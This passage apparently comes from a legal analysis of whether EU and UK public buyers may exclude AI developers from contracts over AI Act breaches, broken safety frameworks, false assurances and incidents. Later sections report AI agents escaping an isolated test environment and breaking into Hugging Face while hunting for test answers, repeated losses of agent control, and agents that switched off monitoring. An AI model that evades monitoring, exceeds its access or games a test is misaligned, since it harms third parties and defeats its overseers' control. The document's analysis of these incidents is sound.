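The Early Detection and Exclusion System (EDES) is closer to a central ban, but it covers only money from the EU budget. It would apply to a developer selling an AI model to the European Commission or the European Parliament, or seeking an EU research grant. It does not apply when a French ministry spends French money. From 2028, EDES will extend to some of the EU funds that member states help manage.

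The rules are in the EU's Financial Regulation. The *Non-exclusion Document* from the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body, reproduces the regulation's exclusion provisions. Article 138 of the regulation requires the authorising officer, the official responsible for the spending, to exclude a supplier guilty of grave professional misconduct. The directive usually permits exclusion for such misconduct but does not require it.

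The regulation also defines grave professional misconduct, which the directive does not. A supplier commits it by violating applicable laws, regulations or the ethical standards of its profession, or by engaging in wrongful conduct that affects its professional credibility and shows intent or gross negligence. The second part closely follows *Forposta*, although "gross negligence" sounds somewhat stricter than the court's "negligence of a certain gravity".

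It is unclear whether the requirement of intent or gross negligence also applies to violations of law. The European Commission's staff report *Early-Detection and Exclusion System (EDES)* (2025) applies it only to the second part. On that reading, a developer that broke a law through ordinary carelessness could be guilty of grave professional misconduct, but the officer would still have to consider whether exclusion was proportionate.

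The regulation's examples include misrepresenting information in a bid or while performing a contract, rigging bids and violating intellectual property rights. None of them concerns product safety, but the list is not exhaustive.

### How the EDES panel works

The authorising officer normally has to ask a central panel for a recommendation if no final judgment or final administrative decision has established the misconduct, or if one has but does not set the length of the exclusion. The panel has an independent chair, two Commission members who share one vote, and a representative of the requesting officer.

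The supplier has three weeks to send written comments and can ask for a short extension. The panel then recommends whether to exclude the supplier and for how long. The maximum is three years for grave professional misconduct and five for fraud or corruption. Authorising officers may depart from the recommendation, but according to the Commission's July 2025 report, none had done so.

The panel cannot investigate, so it depends on audits, regulators' decisions and, above all, reports from the EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, which featured in 90% of the cases referred to the panel in 2024. OLAF looks for misuse of EU money, so a case about an AI safety failure would probably need a decision from an AI regulator or an audit of the contract concerned.

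Such a decision would not have to be final. In *VC v EU-OSHA* (2024), the EU's General Court upheld the exclusion of a company that a national competition authority had fined for bid rigging. A national court had suspended enforcement of the fine during the company's appeal, but the General Court held that the panel could still rely on the authority's findings. Under that judgment, which was itself under appeal in July 2025, a developer that obtained a similar suspension could still be excluded from EU contracts.

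Self-cleaning can also prevent exclusion for grave professional misconduct under EDES, but EDES has more specific rules on evidence than the directive. The supplier must submit measures that an external independent auditor has assessed or that a national or EU authority has found sufficient. An internal promise to test the next model properly would not meet this requirement.

In 2024 the panel received 16 requests and issued eight recommendations, all involving grave professional misconduct:

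| Result | Number | Details |
|---|---|---|
| New exclusion | 4 | Nine months, 30 months, three years, and four and a half years |
| No exclusion | 2 | In one case a cartel member had taken sufficient remedial measures |
| Review of an earlier exclusion | 2 | The panel recommended lifting one and keeping the other |

The longest exclusion concerned a supplier that had paid a member of an EU body for confidential information. The other three involved an undisclosed family connection, misleading information about a grant, and staff who were supposedly working full time on overlapping projects. None of the eight cases, as the Commission summarises them, was about an unsafe product. The panel recommended publication only in the corruption case, so the Commission's website would not show the public which other companies were excluded.

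### One finding under each arrangement

Suppose a regulator fines a developer in May 2027 for falsely telling customers that outside experts had tested its model, and the developer has not reformed. Assume for now that its conduct meets each system's definition of professional misconduct.

| Arrangement | What the finding would do | Who makes the decision |
|---|---|---|
| One British authority | Allow it to exclude the developer from its own procurement | The authority |
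| UK debarment list | Allow a discretionary entry that all authorities must check | A minister, then each authority |
| EU directive | Allow, or in some countries require, exclusion from one procurement | Each authority |
| German register | Nothing, unless the fine is for a listed offence | Each buyer |
| Lithuanian list | Nothing, because no public contract has failed | Each buyer |
| EDES | Require exclusion from EU-budget contracts and grants, if proportionate | The authorising officer, usually after the panel |

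EDES would have the strictest effect, because a single decision could exclude the developer from all EU-budget contracts and grants for up to three years. But the decision might not be published, and it would not bind a national ministry. The UK list would make the finding public and spread it more widely, although authorities could still buy from the developer. Under the directive, the developer might have to defend its record separately in every procurement it entered across the EU, and could be excluded in one country but not in another.

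## Whether breaking AI law counts as professional misconduct

When a developer breaks binding AI law, a buyer may have an official decision to rely on. In the EU, that decision would usually come under the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. The buyer would also have to show that the breach was grave professional misconduct. The UK has no similar statute, so a British buyer would need a ruling under another law, or one from abroad.

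### What the AI Act requires of developers

The Act covers AI models and the systems that companies build from them. Its duties for models fall on "providers" of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every such provider must document certain information for regulators and for companies that build on the model. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

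Providers of the most advanced models have extra duties, because these models could cause harm on a large scale ("systemic risk"). The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must:

- evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate the systemic risks
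- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The Commission's examples of systemic risk include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI. Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice or in some other way.

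The Act's rules start on different dates, and a July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed some of them:

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Original bans on harmful practices, such as manipulative AI | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
| Commission's power to fine those providers | 2 August 2026 |
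| Duty to tell people that they are dealing with a chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
| New bans on systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The last two dates matter to public buyers because deciding who qualifies for public benefits is a high-risk use. Until December 2027, no regulator can find that a supplier of AI for this purpose broke the high-risk rules.

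Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million for breaching the rules on AI models. The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines*.

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models and most systems built by the developer of the underlying model. National authorities supervise most other systems, but many countries were slow to set up national supervision. By March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission their single point of contact, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Buyers are therefore likely to see decisions about large model developers before they see many about smaller suppliers.

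### Enforcement so far

The duties on model providers applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* explains that the Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines only in August 2026.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and were the EU's first step to enforce the Act. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their Article 55 duties.

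In September, after incidents involving AI agents, a Commission spokesman said that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that received requests. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Commission was investigating both after their agents broke into other organisations' systems during the summer. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient.

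No public report of an AI Act fine on a model developer had appeared by early December 2026. A request for information shows only that the AI Office has questions, so a buyer that excluded OpenAI or Anthropic over such a request would have no finding of a breach to rely on.

The investigations may not produce a finding either. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cites say that this exemption covers the testing in these cases. If they are right, a developer could handle a dangerous model carelessly during testing without breaking the Act. A buyer could still argue that the carelessness was professional misconduct, which does not require a breach of law, but it would have to prove the facts without the regulator's help.

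### From an AI Act decision to exclusion

Suppose the Commission fines a developer in March 2028 for releasing a model without testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, and the developer bids for a ministry contract that summer. Whether the ministry can exclude it depends on whether the competition cases apply by analogy. In those cases, none of which involved AI, the Court of Justice accepted a regulator's finding, particularly one that led to a fine, as a reason for exclusion.

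The Commission's decision would be an appropriate means of proof under *Exclusion grounds*, but the ministry might have trouble getting the full text. The AI Office may use information it collects about AI *systems* only for the purposes of the Act, so it could not simply pass its file to a buyer. The ministry could instead ask the developer for the decision, as Munich's utility did with the rail company Vossloh Laeis.

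The contracting authority would then have to show that the breach affects the developer's professional credibility. This looks easier than in the competition cases, because an insurer that makes illegal agreements with car dealers may still be good at insurance, whereas testing a model for serious dangers before release is part of a developer's own work.

Every fine the Commission imposes on a model provider under Article 101 of the Act also comes with a finding on fault, because the Commission can fine providers only for intentional or negligent breaches. A finding of intent should meet the test in *Forposta*, which normally requires intent or serious negligence. A finding of slight negligence might not, so the ministry would need to read the Commission's reasons to see how careless the developer had been.

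Decisions about AI systems are less helpful, because the AI Office can find non-compliance without finding fault. The new ban on sexual images is an exception in practice. It covers systems designed to produce such images and systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce them because the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. A developer that breaks this ban has either intended the harm or failed to take reasonable precautions against it, which is close to what *Forposta* requires.

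The ministry would still have to consider gravity and integrity, which vary a great deal from one breach to another. The assessments below are inferences from the general tests:

| Breach of the AI Act | Case for exclusion |
|---|---|
| The developer completes its technical documentation three weeks late | Weak, unless it is one of many similar breaches |
| It tests for a risk, but the Commission finds the tests inadequate | Uncertain, and dependent on whether the developer should have known |
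| Its managers release a model knowing that a required test is missing | Strong |
| It hides a serious incident, or lies to the AI Office about one | Very strong, because the dishonesty itself casts doubt on its integrity |
| It breaks a promise that the Commission has made legally binding | Strong, because the developer already knew of the regulator's concern |

The size of the fine is a useful but imperfect guide to how serious the breach was. The maximum depends on turnover, so a very large company can receive a large fine for a moderate breach.

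The argument is simpler under EDES, the EU institutions' own exclusion system, because its definition of grave professional misconduct covers violations of law. So the European Parliament would not need an analogy with competition law to exclude a developer that had broken the AI Act.

### The case against exclusion

A developer could reply that its breach was technical or was its first. The preamble to the procurement directive supports this reply where the irregularity is minor, and the reply is stronger because the AI Act is new. Companies have known for decades that price fixing is illegal, but they have had little time to learn what counts as an adequate assessment of systemic risk. EU legislators postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards were late.

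This argument is convincing for a developer that honestly tried to comply and got it wrong. It is weak for a developer that skipped a test it knew the law required, and novelty does not excuse misleading a regulator.

A second objection is that the AI Act has its own penalties. A developer that has paid a fine of 3% of its turnover, and perhaps withdrawn its model, might argue that also losing public contracts would be excessive. It could point out that the 2026 amendments require authorities, in some cases, to take account of fines the company has already received for the same conduct.

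A fine for breaking AI law does not replace exclusion, because exclusion protects the buyer. Competition authorities can also impose very large fines, and the Court of Justice still allowed buyers to exclude companies those authorities had fined. Fines matter more when the buyer decides whether exclusion is proportionate. If the fine led the developer to reform its release process, the buyer may no longer need protection.

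The developer might also argue that EU legislators would have provided for exclusion from public contracts in the AI Act if they had wanted it. The Act's main powers over model providers, in Articles 91 to 93 and Article 101, are to demand information, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. For AI systems, the EU's 2026 amendments add binding commitments and daily penalty payments. None of these measures is a ban on public contracts. By contrast, the EU's 2023 regulation on deforestation lists temporary exclusion from public procurement, for up to 12 months, among its penalties.

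The comparison with deforestation shows that exclusion is not an automatic penalty for breaking the AI Act, but it does not rule out a buyer considering the breach. The buyer's power to exclude comes from the procurement directive, so the AI Act does not need to grant it. The EU's general regulation on enforcing competition law does not mention exclusion from public contracts either.

The Act also leaves member states some room to set penalties, including non-monetary ones, for breaches that national authorities handle. A state might try to use that room to let its AI regulator ban companies from public contracts. But under the Portuguese railway case, it could not make that ban the only way to exclude them.

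A more practical obstacle is that many investigations may end without a finding. If a company under investigation over an AI system offers commitments that would ensure compliance with the Act, the AI Office can make them binding and close the case. The Commission has a similar power over models with systemic risk. This may be the fastest way to make a model safer, but it leaves buyers with a list of promised improvements and no official finding that the developer did anything wrong. They would have to prove the misconduct themselves, and the commitments would count in the developer's favour when it argued that it had reformed.

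On balance, current EU law probably allows a public buyer to exclude a developer on the basis of a fine for deliberately or very carelessly releasing a dangerous model without the required tests. The objections hold mainly against excluding companies for small or honest mistakes, which buyers should not do anyway.

### Which British rulings could count

The UK government announced in the King's Speech of July 2024 that it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful AI models. Parliament had not passed such a law by early December 2026. A developer can therefore release an untested model in the UK without breaking a statute written for frontier AI, although it may break another law.

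Three existing regulators could issue relevant rulings. The Information Commissioner enforces data protection law, which covers the personal data that developers train on and that their models reveal. In 2022 the Commissioner fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, more than £7.5 million for collecting images of people from the internet. Clearview argued that British data protection law did not apply to its activities, and the case was still in litigation more than three years later.

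The Competition and Markets Authority can decide whether a company has broken consumer law, and fine it, without going to court. It could act against a developer that told consumers its chatbot had passed safety tests that never took place. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires online services to protect users from illegal content.

The UK's AI Security Institute knows more about frontier models than any of these regulators, but it is a research body and cannot rule that a developer has broken the law. Its test results could still help a buyer.

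Few of these rulings would satisfy paragraph 11(2) of the Procurement Act by themselves, because regulators rarely rule on a supplier's integrity. For example, a ruling that a developer had no lawful basis for using some personal data would probably not be enough. A ruling that it lied about its safety tests should come much closer to meeting the test, because the Act's first example of professional misconduct is dishonesty. The buyer could still use either ruling as evidence.

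### Ofcom's investigation into Grok images

The best British test so far concerns Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In January 2026 there were widespread reports that people had used Grok on the social network X to create and share sexual images of real people, including children. On 12 January Ofcom began investigating X Internet Unlimited Company, which provides X.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) set out to examine whether the company had properly assessed the risks of illegal and harmful content and had protected its users. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of the company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Before Ofcom can make a final decision against the company, it must issue a provisional notice and consider the company's response.

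Nearly 11 months later, the case was still open and Ofcom had published no provisional notice. In October it narrowed the investigation to illegal content. It had discovered that some users could see pornography without proving they were adults, a problem not directly related to the Grok reports. X fixed this immediately, and Ofcom stopped pursuing X's child protection duties without deciding whether X had broken them.

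This outcome may be good for X's users, but it gives a public buyer very little evidence to use. The buyer has a description of a quickly fixed problem under the children's duties, and only an open investigation into the Grok images. To act now, it would have to gather its own evidence, hear the company's side and decide for itself whether the conduct was professional misconduct.

A more basic limitation is that the case concerns X as a place where users share content. The duties at issue apply to "user-to-user" services, and a developer whose chatbot only answers the person using it may not owe them. In February 2026, Ofcom drew attention to the Act's limitations in relation to AI chatbots in *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act*. Even a final decision against X would not be a ruling on how xAI had built or tested Grok. A buyer considering a bid from xAI would first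 have to establish that X's conduct counted against xAI.

If Ofcom finds a breach, its reasons will matter more than the fine. A finding that the company misjudged a new kind of risk for a few days would be weak evidence of misconduct. But if the evidence shows that managers knew what Grok was producing and chose to leave it running, the buyer could treat that as a serious breach of the standards expected of the business.

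### Findings from other countries

The largest AI developers are mostly American, so the first useful ruling against one of them may well come from the United States. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents. It also prohibits certain false statements about catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires safety frameworks and incident reports too.

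Suppose a Californian court finds that a developer told the public its model had passed a safety test when its managers knew the model had failed. The developer then bids for contracts in Paris and Leeds.

The buyer in Paris could use the judgment as evidence. Article 57(4)(c) does not require the proof to come from an EU authority, and conduct in California can affect a company's credibility in France. But the judgment would not be conclusive, because the buyer would still have to explain why the lie met the EU test.

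The council in Leeds could go further, because paragraph 11(2) does not specify a country and a foreign ruling can probably count by itself. Unlike the mandatory grounds on convictions, paragraph 11 does not require the conduct to be an offence in the UK, so the council would not have to find a British equivalent of SB 53. If the judgment clearly established serious dishonesty, it might satisfy paragraph 11(2) on its own. It would be safer for the council to make its own finding as well, using the judgment as its main evidence.

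An AI Act decision, like a Californian one, would not be legally binding in the UK, but a British authority could read it and might find the facts it needed there. A French buyer could use a ruling by Ofcom or the Information Commissioner in the same way.

Under California's SB 53, the Attorney General has to sue to obtain a penalty, and the parties may settle before a court decides anything. If the developer admits nothing, the settlement shows that there was a dispute but does not prove misconduct. Penalties are also limited to $1 million per violation, which is tiny for a company with billions in revenue. A European buyer used to judging gravity by the size of the fine could therefore badly underestimate a serious case.

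## Whether broken safety promises, false assurances and incidents count

Many of the promises AI developers make about testing dangerous models are voluntary, so a developer can break one without breaking any law. A buyer that wants to exclude the developer will then probably have no regulator's decision to rely on. It will have to prove the facts itself and persuade a court that breaking the promise was misconduct.

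### What developers have promised

AI developers make their main voluntary promises in safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Each framework lists some dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describes the tests and safeguards the company will use as its models get closer to them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, agreed to publish such frameworks.

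The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter sets out shared commitments for developers of models with systemic risk. Developers who sign it promise to write a safety framework and send it to the AI Office, assess each model's risks before release, decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and report serious incidents.

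The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. No large Chinese developer was on the list.

The Code has some legal weight because the Commission considers a company's commitments under it when setting a fine. But developers can comply with the AI Act in other ways, so a buyer cannot assume that a breach of the Code is also a breach of the law.

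### Broken promises in EU law

Under *Forposta*, the buyer would have to show wrongful conduct that affects the developer's professional credibility. As with a breach of the AI Act, this effect is fairly easy to show, because customers rely on a developer's tests to know whether its model is safe.

The "wrongful" requirement is harder to meet. The examples in the directive's preamble are all breaches of legal rules, and the leading cases were about competition law or contracts. A safety framework is usually neither a law nor a contract, and companies tend to reserve the right to change theirs. A developer could argue that it published its intentions and later changed them.

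That defence works best for a developer that changed its mind in public. If a company announces that it is releasing a model without a promised test and explains why, buyers may think the decision reckless, but they will struggle to say that it casts doubt on the company's integrity. If the company drops the test but leaves the promise on its website, it lets customers rely on something it knows to be untrue. Under *Forposta*, professional misconduct covers more than breaches of formal professional rules, and secretly breaking a safety promise seems to qualify.

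The buyer also needs evidence of fault. A manager who knowingly waives a test acts with intent, whereas an engineer who mistakenly runs an outdated version of the test has probably not been negligent enough for the buyer to exclude the developer.

A breach of the Code is a somewhat better basis for exclusion than a breach of a company's own framework. Most large Western developers signed the Code, so it is evidence of what a careful developer does, and a court can use it to judge how far a company fell short.

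For EU-budget contracts, the European Union's *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2024/2509* (2024) also counts breaches of a profession's ethical standards. But AI developers don't belong to a profession with written standards, so the official would probably have to prove wrongful conduct that was intentional or grossly negligent.

### Is a company's own framework a professional standard?

The UK's wording is more promising for buyers. Under the UK Parliament's definition of professional misconduct, a standard must be "applicable to the supplier" but can be voluntary. A British authority therefore does not have to show that a promise was legally binding, but it must still show that a document the company wrote for itself counts as such a standard.

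The framework is probably "applicable to the supplier". Parliament did not limit who may write a standard, and a company that publishes rules for its own conduct and tells customers it follows them can hardly argue that those rules do not apply to it.

It is much more doubtful that the standard is a *professional* one. The phrase normally suggests rules shared by people in the same line of work, such as an auditor's duty to be independent. A framework looks more like company policy. If every company policy counted, a developer that promised 20 tests and ran 18 could be guilty of misconduct, while a rival that promised and ran only five would not be. Developers would have a good reason to promise as little as possible.

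A company can also rewrite its own standard. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic changed the threshold for novel weapons in its framework. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, its models may give significant help to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, Anthropic might have had to treat it as crossed. There may be good technical reasons for the change, but it shows that a standard can do little to bind a company that is free to rewrite it.

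An authority should therefore look for support outside the developer's own framework. If most leading developers promise to test before release whether their models could help with biological weapons, and have also signed the Seoul commitments or the EU Code, the authority can argue that such testing has become an industry standard. The developer's framework is then evidence that it accepted the standard. This argument works well for the basic duty to test before release, but fails for a promise that only one company has made. Against Meta, the authority could rely on the Seoul commitments but hardly on the EU Code, which Meta refused to sign.

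Two other routes avoid the problem. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a developer that breaches its framework may also be breaking the law. The Act's wording also covers "ethical" as well as professional standards. An authority could argue that releasing a model without checking for a known danger to life is unethical whatever the company had promised, though it would be wise not to rest the whole decision on that.

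### False statements in a bid

A buyer can deal with false assurances more easily than broken promises, because lying is wrong whatever the legal status of the promise. False assurances are easiest to deal with when the developer makes them to the buyer.

The EU ground on negligently misleading information and the UK ground on acting improperly in a procurement both cover false statements in a bid, and neither requires the buyer to prove an intention to deceive. The people who write bids are often not the people who run the tests. If a salesperson copies "fully tested before release" from an old document in good faith and nobody checks it, the company has still been careless.

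The case will often depend on what the buyer asked. An assurance such as "Our models undergo rigorous safety testing" is so vague that it is almost impossible to disprove. The buyer would do better to ask, "Did you complete every test that your safety framework required for this version of the model before you released it? If not, which tests did you leave out?" The buyer needs no technical staff to ask this. The developer has to answer yes or no, and someone will have records that show whether the answer was true.

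A developer may truthfully say in its bid that it tested the model it is offering, then replace that model six months into the contract with one it has not tested. The original answer would still have been true, so the buyer would need a contract term requiring the developer to repeat the assurance for each new version.

### False statements to the public

If the developer made the statement only on its website or in a published report, the buyer must rely on the misconduct grounds. In the UK, the obvious one is dishonesty.

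The Procurement Act does not define dishonesty, but English courts generally use the test from the UK Supreme Court's 2017 decision in *Ivey v Genting Casinos*. The court first establishes what the person knew or believed. It then asks whether ordinary decent people would consider the conduct dishonest given that knowledge or belief.

A false statement of fact is much easier to deal with than a doubtful opinion. A company knows whether "Outside experts tested this model in March" is true. But "We believe the risk is low" is dishonest only if the company didn't believe it, or left out something that would have changed how readers understood it.

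### The dispute over Anthropic's August risk report

A recent dispute falls between those two examples. One of Anthropic's concerns is that AI could speed up AI research so much that safety work can't keep pace. Under its framework, a doubling of the pace of progress counts as an early warning. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic said in its August 2026 report on the risks of its models that it had not reached this threshold but was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

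Anthropic had also given a private version of the report to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR takes no payment from developers, though they give it access to their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" at the company.

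The difference between the public and private versions, which Brinsa (2026) compares in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, makes this a possible integrity question. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up of its research from AI, but one that still fell short of a doubling. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

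A buyer who wanted to call this dishonest would focus on Anthropic's failure to say that it thought it might already have crossed the threshold. Literally true statements can still mislead, and a reader deciding whether to worry would have wanted to know this. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in the answer, since it had written the threshold and would have had to act on it. METR had already objected, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* on the February report, that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI research became fully automated.

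Still, I would not expect a careful authority to get far with it. 

Anthropic's published statement matched its central estimate, and the company told readers that its confidence had fallen. It also gave the fuller version to an outside evaluator that was free to criticise it, which suggests it was not trying to hide something. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the August report, credits the company with revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose.

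The evidence is also hard to interpret. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of what Anthropic redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations". Brinsa reports that most of the METR team thought progress had roughly doubled by October, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra went further and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

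Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details that could help other labs go faster.

On this evidence, exclusion would probably fail under both regimes. The case looks like a disputed judgment that the company presented favourably. It would look very different if the private version had given a central estimate of 2.6 while the public one still gave "less than two". A worried buyer can ask Anthropic about the episode, and a false answer in the bid would be a much simpler ground for exclusion.

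### The break-in at Hugging Face

After an incident, by contrast, nobody disputes that something went badly wrong, but the harm does not show how much the developer was to blame.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing experimental models' hacking skills when AI agents running on them escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California's lawsuit alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently while looking for the answers to the test.

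OpenAI let outside investigators spend six days at its premises, on behalf of METR, to understand how the agents behaved and worked together. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is useful evidence of what happened, but they did not investigate whether OpenAI's managers had been negligent.

In its report on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that the models had got around its isolation controls and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of its own research infrastructure. It promised better isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. After California sued, an OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the state was singling out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered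 changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, is much more critical of OpenAI. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, after telling the public that it ran such tests under strict control. The company allegedly "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, and it learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face told it. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

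These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

### How careless the developer must have been

The three sets of rules ask for different degrees of fault:

| Rules | Fault required |
|---|---|
| EU directive | Normally intent, or negligence of a certain gravity |
| EU-budget contracts (EDES) | Intent or gross negligence, unless the developer broke a law or its profession's ethical standards |
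| UK Act | None stated, but the conduct must be misconduct that brings the developer's integrity into question |

The UK test is worded more loosely than the EU test, but in practice a British authority would still need to show some fault by the developer, because a pure accident is not misconduct and is not evidence about its integrity.

California's phrase "ignored or missed" covers two different cases. If staff saw that agents had escaped and managers let the tests continue, almost anyone would call that serious negligence, and perhaps worse. If nobody noticed, the buyer has to ask why. Missing one alert among thousands may be ordinary carelessness, but running hundreds of agents with dangerous skills and hardly any monitoring could still be grave.

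The best evidence would therefore be internal: the alerts, who read them, what they decided and what a safer test environment would have cost. Technical findings about the models are not enough. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, which may be longer than a procurement lasts. Such an investigation would help a buyer most in judging whether the behaviour might recur, but someone would still have to examine what the managers knew.

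OpenAI says that every major lab has identified the same challenge. If careful rivals had similar escapes, the July incident is weaker evidence that OpenAI was unusually careless. But OpenAI should have planned for a risk that the whole industry had identified.

Repeated losses of control could show a pattern of carelessness. The gap between the figures of 80 and 27 incidents could also be evidence of a false assurance, but only if OpenAI had led people to believe that 27 was the total, because leaving some incidents unpublished is not in itself a lie.

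Even a win for California might not settle the matter for a European buyer. The state is suing under its public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice can be "fraudulent" under the Unfair Competition Law if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company didn't intend it to. A judgment on that basis would not by itself establish dishonesty in the UK or intent in the EU, so the buyer would have to read the judge's findings of fact. A settlement without an admission would be even less useful.

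Recurrence also matters, particularly in the UK. OpenAI can point to the new safeguards and to its cooperation with outside investigators. The EU institutions' rules expressly treat cooperation as a mitigating factor when it helps the competent authority. But Boone reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. A British authority could ask whether the circumstances behind the July incident had ended.

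As of early December 2026, a public buyer has an admitted incident, a respectable outside report on the agents' behaviour and a set of serious but untested allegations. This is ample reason to question OpenAI, but an EU buyer would need to find its own evidence of serious negligence before excluding the company. A British authority that excluded OpenAI now would be taking a considerable legal risk.

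### Unsafe performance of a public contract

If the failure happens under a public contract, the buyer can usually avoid arguments about the supplier's integrity, because the poor-performance grounds depend on whether the supplier did what it had agreed to do.

Suppose a benefits agency buys a model to spot fraud, and the model keeps flagging innocent people. Later buyers in the EU can exclude the supplier for this if the agency ended the contract over it. Buyers in the UK can also do so if the supplier had a proper chance to improve and failed. For their own contracts, the EU institutions can count significant deficiencies in meeting a main obligation if an official, an auditor or the anti-fraud office discovers them through a check, even if nobody ended the contract or claimed damages.

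All of this depends on what the contract required. An agency that buys "a fraud detection service" and specifies only its uptime will find it hard to complain about safety. It could instead make the developer's own safety framework, as it stood on the date of signature, a term of the contract. Breaking the framework would then breach a public contract, and it would matter much less whether the framework is also a professional standard.

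### A developer that skips its tests and says it ran them

Suppose that on 11 January 2027 a developer called Alderway publishes a safety framework, promising to test whether each new model can help with cyberattacks before releasing it. On 4 May it releases a model without those tests, which are behind schedule. The head of product has approved the release in writing to keep the launch date.

On 15 June, Alderway bids for two contracts, one with a Dutch ministry and one with an English council. Both buyers ask whether it completed all the tests in its framework before release, and give marks for the answer. Alderway answers yes. On 20 September, before either buyer has chosen a winner, a newspaper publishes the head of product's approval.

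Alderway admits that the document is genuine. It says that its bid team did not know about the missing tests, and that the model passed when Alderway ran them in August.

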